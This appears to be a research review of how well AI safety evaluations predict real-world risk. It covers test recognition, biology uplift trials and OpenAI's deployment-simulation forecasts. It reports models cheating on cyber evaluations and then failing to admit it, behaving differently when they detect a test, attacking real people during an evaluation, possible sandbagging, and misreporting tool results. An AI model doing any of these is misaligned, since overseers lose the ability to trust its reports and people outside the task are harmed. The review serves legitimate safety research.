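The ratings depend on judgment. The review rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made that "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". Nobody can settle which scoring is right without an independent standard. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that they included too many striking positive findings, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

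Better tests may not fully solve the problem. The review suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. For example, the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to give it the opportunity, which could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

### When testers draw out too little

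A score may not carry over to real use, partly because testers draw out less ability than a determined user would. Better supporting software alone greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the memory-flaw test. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that such software remains a key factor in what models can do. Asking a model only once can also understate what a user could get. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model may refuse a request at first but provide the information after several follow-up questions.

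The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, underestimated how quickly they would improve. It spent five months building a simulated company network that was meant to be its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI regards the results for this model and GPT-6 Astra as a conservative estimate of their abilities. But the network had no human defenders, and the models had none of their usual safeguards. The result may therefore overstate how easily someone could use the models against a real company, even if it understates what they can do.

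Making tests safer can widen the gap between test conditions and real attacks, because real attackers don't face the same restrictions. The AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in cyber tests to match the tools an attacker would have. It tightened its controls after agents used that access against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

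Cheating can also make scores too high. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. Undetected cheating could therefore misrank models as well as inflate their scores. Testers can't rely on asking the models whether they cheated, because the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

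### When models recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at detecting signs of a test, such as inconsistent tool responses, so a test that is realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next. To measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, researchers need to know how often it classifies each as a test, since it might classify everything that way.

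An OpenAI study from November compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The models were therefore between about 2.4 and 18 times as likely to mention being tested in a test as in real use. These counts miss any case in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it. That may become a bigger problem, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

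The models behaved worse in the test than in use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their test results seemed to depend heavily on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. The test may therefore have ranked the models usefully while overstating how often they misbehave. But this is based on only six models and a rough matching of test cases to real ones, and the audit showed that a correlation across seven models can be very unreliable.

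Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine Claude Mythos 5.2. It found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The percentage doesn't measure whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) urges the company to measure that effect.

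In a small experiment, the blogger peralice (2026) measured the effect by adding a line to a task telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. According to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the result is tentative, but it suggests that a test's validity can change from one version of a model to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly the American rate within a few months. The loss-of-control review's negative verdict on situational awareness is out of date as far as recognizing tests is concerned.

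Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it when deployed.

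Most of these figures come from tests of behavior, which measure what the model chooses to do. In a dangerous-capability test, recognizing the test lowers a model's score only if the model then holds back. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possible. As Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes it, a model might underperform because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release. Comparing tests could easily miss this, because a model that held back on two biology tests would score low on both, so the results would agree.

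### How much certainty comparisons between tests can support

Under GRADE, comparisons of this kind start at low certainty. For a claim about harm, they drop to very low because no study in the comparison measured harm and most covered about 20 models or fewer. Agreement among forecasters could support low certainty about the direction of a risk, because the forecasters were at least asked about harm. Close agreement between two tests doesn't raise the certainty level, because it may come from the models' general capability or a flaw the tests share.

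The evidence is somewhat stronger for the narrower claim that one test can stand in for another, because researchers measure this directly. The link between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks could support a rating of low certainty for models like those in the audit.

When an early-warning test doesn't predict the results of the test it was built to predict, at least one of the two isn't working as intended. Such disagreement can be more useful than agreement, because a company can discover the problem before anyone is harmed.

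## Trials of what people can do with AI help

Uplift trials compare what people manage to do with AI and without it. Unlike checks of one test against another, they include people using the model.

### The Active Site trial

The largest such trial in a biology laboratory, the one the forecasters had tried to predict, took place in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

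Each person worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three were core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

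The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and Active Site then blocked AI tools for the internet group. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

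Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
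| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

When everyone was counted, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, the two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on any core task or on measuring RNA. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in cloning.

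### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so luck could easily have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, the completion rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and AI would have appeared to double the chance of success. The AI group's actual completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times.

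The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect of AI help and weak evidence against a moderate one. Four of the nine completions came from the AI group and five from the other. Given nine completions in total, the probability of that split is about 24% if AI makes no difference, about 10% if it doubles the chance of success, and only 1.6% if it quadruples it. The likelihood ratio between no effect and a doubling is therefore about 2.5, so someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should still give the doubling a 29% chance.

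Active Site had planned for far more completions, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

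The team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

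The pooled estimate draws on several hundred results rather than nine, so it is the better guide to whether AI helped at all. But the team had not planned this analysis in advance, and an average over five tasks is a less direct measure of what matters, whether someone can complete the whole sequence. Success also seems to have clustered in a few capable people. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If those successes had been independent, about 2% would have managed both, yet 6.6% completed both and cell culture as well. AI's effect on the most capable novices may therefore matter more than its effect on the average novice, but nine completions are too few to show what that effect is.

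### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave a very different impression of models from the same period. In it, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and some tasks lasted up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

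The study was less controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 with scientific and programming experience each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Some participants had tested language models before. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time. This makes the comparison with experts weaker than the one between novices with and without AI. These weaknesses are still unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

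Models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, a little above the expert average, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. Part of that gap exists because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with the models their participants had. The novices evidently failed either to get the models' best answers or to recognize them.

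Some of the contrast between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Since 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, AI could have raised that rate at most 1.8-fold. For measuring liquids, the limit was about 1.3-fold. A fourfold gain is possible only where people without AI mostly fail. The internet group did mostly fail at cloning and virus production, so AI could have had a large effect on those tasks, but no large effect appeared.

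The nature of the work probably explains more. On a computer-based test, a novice can get full credit by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to understand the model's instructions, carry them out by hand and check them against what the cells or samples are doing. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Two-fifths of their AI group never uploaded an image, though sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. People who used AI more were not more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the internet group had a good alternative for learning techniques. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

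People can also fail to benefit from AI help on tasks that require no manual skill. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do about it. The models excel at standardized tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on online searches or their own judgment. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good advice with bad. Test questions avoid the first problem because their writers have already included the relevant details.

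The two biology studies allow one rough comparison between a gain on tests and a gain in the laboratory. They show that the size of a gain on a test can't be assumed to hold in the laboratory. Both measures rose, however, so the studies don't show that test scores are irrelevant to laboratory success. A single comparison can't establish whether larger gains on tests generally go with larger gains in the laboratory.

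### Where the advice went wrong

The AI group did better at cell culture, which depends on manual technique, but no better at cloning, which is partly design work on a computer. This would be surprising if the main obstacle were tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND offered an explanation in a joint analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their co-authors went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on an early part of the cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them.

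Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group got far enough to request materials, and 12 went on to complete the task. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method, which left 29 whose design could have worked. The original coding had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, which made it look as though most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and the notebooks showed that people often then used the wrong ones.

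The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, whereas the original coding implied a rate of 21%. If all 60 had started from a sound design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high. People who picked the right design may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with a wrong design might have failed later anyway.

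These figures also cover only people who had AI. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though AI users made their first requests sooner, so the models' advice may have been no worse than what people worked out from the internet. The transcripts explain why AI users had no advantage in cloning, but they don't show that AI held them back.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts than the 2025 models did. If bad design advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial with newer models could find more uplift even if the novices were just as clumsy.

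Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for security. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, in a laboratory already equipped for them. Inexperience is clearly an obstacle over eight weeks, but the trial was too short to show how long it would remain one for someone who kept practicing.

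### Smaller trials, and a robot

The other laboratory trials are tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave ten people with no laboratory experience one common but complex task. Five had AI and the internet, and five had the internet alone. The results leaned toward the AI group, but with groups this small, even four successes against one would not have been statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human studies published since 2023, lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

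Companies more often ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. In Anthropic's tests of its 2025 models, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 partly because of its result.

Trials with experts have also begun to show an effect. A 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Better models are the most likely reason for the change, but the exercises differed, so the two results don't measure a trend.

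Reflection ran one of the newest company trials before it released its Beam model in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Outside specialists helped draw up a list of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Because the trial compared two models, it tests what Beam would add for somebody who already has Kimi K3, not what either model adds for somebody who already has the internet. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

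A graded plan is itself a surrogate for success in the laboratory. SecureBio has directly checked one type of computer-based task against a laboratory result. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, evading DNA-order screening, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks, although the experts often struggled with the programming rather than the biology.

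The team then tested the robot task in a real laboratory. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, then relayed error messages to the model until the code ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

There was no comparison group, so this was not an uplift trial. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The result does show that a good score on this task can reflect output that works physically. The Active Site volunteers had access to a model from the same o4-mini family and showed no measurable gain in cloning. But the robot task was well documented, and a machine carried out the instructions exactly. A novice's difficulty in following or questioning advice matters less when a model can send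 its output straight to a machine.

### Correlates of uplift

Trials are too slow to cover every release, so SecureBio hopes to use trial data to find "correlates of uplift", test items that track how well people do with AI. Developers could then give those items to each new model.

Vaccine researchers do something similar with immune markers. In a large trial, they measure antibodies in people's blood soon after vaccination and record who later falls ill. If people with more antibodies fall ill less often, and the pattern holds in several trials, researchers can measure antibodies instead of illness when they test a similar vaccine. Regulators authorized COVID-19 boosters adapted to the omicron variant largely on antibody data, without waiting for new trials that counted cases. But a marker that works for one type of vaccine may fail for another that protects people in a different way, and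 a new variant can change how many antibodies a person needs.

A trial of one AI model can't show whether a higher test score goes with more success, because everyone who uses the model shares its score. In a large vaccine trial, by contrast, each person has their own antibody level, so researchers can compare levels with outcomes across thousands of people. Active Site's participants could switch freely among several models, which makes it hard to link anyone's success to a particular model's score.

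One solution is to measure something that does vary from person to person, such as whether the advice each participant received at a given step was right. The cloning analysis suggests an item that tests whether a model can choose the right pieces, a step people have to get past because nobody can assemble the right product from the wrong pieces. The item should use prompts as vague and incomplete as the ones novices wrote, since expert-written questions would miss the weakness that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Newer models should do better on such an item, so more novices with AI should complete the cloning task, which a new trial could check.

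The other solution is to repeat the trial with different models. In a proposal published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial recommends large trials about every six months. The results would validate the tests that companies run on each model in between. This would work only for releases that a company can reverse or restrict later, so it is poorly suited to models that people can download.

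Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than SecureBio's comparison of tests and trials suggested. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Skilled staff were the scarcer resource, since four people spent more than a year on the trial. METR adds that including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true of the logistics, but comparing models requires enough people using each one, and groups of about 77 were already too small.

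To validate a set of items, researchers would need:

- trials of several models, from weak to strong, with the same laboratory tasks
- an internet-only group each time, because search tools and novices' habits change too
- each model's result on every item, recorded before the trial, for the same version that participants use
- success rates for individual steps, since so few people complete the whole sequence
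- further models that played no part in choosing the items, to check that the items still predict success.

Without that last check, some questions would seem to predict uplift by chance alone. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. If each of the 322 questions in the virology test ranked five models at random, we would expect two or three to match the order of uplift perfectly. If a trial were run every six months with one model in each, collecting even five results would take two years, and by then the first models would be long out of date.

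Researchers can at least narrow down the candidates now. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analyzed individual test items and found that many are no longer informative about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk, and trial data could show whether they are relevant in practice. Some tests also resemble laboratory work more closely than the virology questions do, although this does not prove that their scores track what novices achieve. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw data from routine experiments, and SecureBio has a test on methods that its experts consider essential in any molecular biology laboratory.

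### How volunteers differ from attackers

Items that passed all these checks would predict how volunteers do on harmless tasks. A real attempt would be harder than the Active Site trial in several respects. The trial's virus is generally easier to make than influenza, participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, the cloning task was simplified, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project.

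In other ways, an attacker's task would be easier than the volunteers'. The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home. An attacker could take years, recruit a friend with training, and learn how to get better answers out of a model. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the help AI gives in practice. A trial could also underestimate how many people would succeed but get the ratio between the two groups' success rates about right.

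Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from the biological sciences, and were paid by the hour with a bonus at the end. Neither this trial nor the Los Alamos one included experienced biologists, who can spot a bad answer and already have the manual skills. If SecureBio is right that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable before they had AI help, both trials left out the group that matters most. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

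Most of the trials also lack safeguards. The Active Site trial was run with the filters off, so it doesn't show how much help an ordinary user would get. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. That result was a warning about the products of 2025, but it is weak evidence about the filters on current ones.

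The results go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Its estimate of 1.42 describes mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training. The internet-only results should stay useful for longer, because they give later trials a baseline that experts had only argued about. However, AI-generated answers in ordinary search results will make it harder to keep a control group free of AI.

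Researchers also can't recruit people who intend to cause harm. A trial can estimate how much AI improves the chances of someone who tries, but researchers need other evidence to estimate how many people would try and whether access to AI changes that number.

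## Predictions checked against records of real use

Uplift trials rely on volunteers, but AI companies also have records of what real users ask for and how the models reply. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how often a new model will give bad replies, and then to count how often it did. This method, called deployment simulation, compares predictions with outcomes from actual use, which hardly any other evidence in this field does. But it counts bad replies, few of which lead to serious harm.

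### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation replaces OpenAI's deliberately difficult safety prompts with a random sample of ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The team samples messages that users recently sent to the current model. It keeps the conversation up to each message and deletes the rest.
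2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for every kind of misbehavior on the list. The share it marks as bad is the forecast, which the team freezes.
5. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

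If the grader marks 20 of 100,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Experts don't have to estimate what a test score means for the real world. That estimate was the weakest part of the risk models.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the four releases give three sets of forecasts.

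The list has 20 categories. Eleven cover content, such as harassment, extremist propaganda, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before the team first looked at the outcomes.

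### How well it predicted larger shifts

The most widely quoted result concerns the 13 cases in which a content category's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's standard difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

The gap is less impressive than it looks because the two methods disagreed on only five of the 13 shifts, and three of those five concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and were marked wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of ten shifts right and the difficult prompts got seven. Only four of the 13 shifts come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, although the simulation got all four right. When smaller shifts are included, the simulation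 was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16.

The simulation can also forecast rates. Across all three sets of forecasts and all 20 categories, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling as the same size of change whether the behavior is common or rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

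A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviors are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave extremist content in fewer than five. Anyone who knew of similar differences in the previous model could have ranked the categories fairly well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the observed rates. Using the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 with either forecast.

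The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
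| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of misreporting tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A forecast based on the previous model's record would have predicted no change.

### Compared with a forecast of no change

Before seeing the outcomes, the team chose its main test: whether the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but it failed the test because its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the counts later observed, was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.6567, so if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

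Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates shifted by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. OpenAI reasonably argues that the large shifts matter most, but before a release a developer can't know which rates will shift, only where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

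The comparison with the difficult prompts also became weaker as the team corrected its work. The team had used earlier models' results on those prompts to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. The original forecasts from March did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had made those estimates look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this last result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the data. They also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had favored their method in the main test. The team registered its forecasts and published the results of each version, so outsiders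 can follow these changes.

Shorter accounts omit the failed test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with unchanged rates. OpenAI's own announcement reports that comparison only for categories whose rates shifted by a factor of 1.5 or more, where the simulation did better.

### The 21-fold miss

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic in its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied that the behavior would become rarer, when in fact it became about three times as common.

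To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real conversations it had already had with users. If the simulation had matched the product, the rates would have been about the same in the new replies as in the originals. For the worst forecasts the rates differed, so most of the error came from the simulated setting rather than from changes in what users asked. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and reports having fixed this. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

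This explanation is well supported, but the error still matters for the forecasts OpenAI actually made. The team could identify the fault only because GPT-5.4 had already been released. Before a release, a developer would not know whether an alarming or reassuring number came from the model or the software.

Real misbehavior rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Users' habits change, and OpenAI sometimes edits a model's standing instructions after release. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues found signs that using only the most recent conversations would have improved the forecasts.

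### Searching for new kinds of misbehavior

A forecast can only cover behavior someone has thought to count, so the method includes an audit. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team reports that its audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehavior the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the team ran the audit afterwards and the behavior was fairly common.

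For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. The team concluded that any new kind must occur less than about once in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of it containing fewer than ten would be about half a percent. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times, and the team had only the calculator case to support that assumption.

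The simulated conversations also rarely look like tests to a model. Asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. At least for ordinary chat, this removes one of the main reasons to distrust a test result, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Forecasts with old public conversations

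Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. They started from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates from real use in 19 categories.

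The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the true rate could be 1 or 100 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can separate a common failure from a very rare one, but they often can't show whether a new model is better than the last. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

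For six categories that mostly arise when a model works as an agent, the forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, so old conversations can bring out a fault that only a newer model has.

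Some of the signs the graders look for appear in a model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error in forecasts of misconduct by the model rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most, to about three times its previous size, in forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations about high-stakes misbehavior. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). But Sheahan and Carroll did not have the other companies' records of real use, so this result shows only that the two tests agree. They acknowledge that both tests may simply reflect a model's general quality. Their grader,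 an OpenAI model, may also have favored other OpenAI models. A second grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have had the same bias.

OpenAI's own staff produced all these results using the company's records and graders, with nothing like the independent sensors behind EPSS. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to check how well public conversations predict the behavior of their own models. Such a check would show whether the method works outside the GPT-5 series, and it would be more convincing with an independent grader.

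### Forecasts for later models

A forum post by OpenAI researchers, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that safety tests "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses." OpenAI included experimental forecasts in its safety document for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company will make such comparisons a priority. Fixing a forecast in advance is of little use unless the company also keeps its method of measurement the same.

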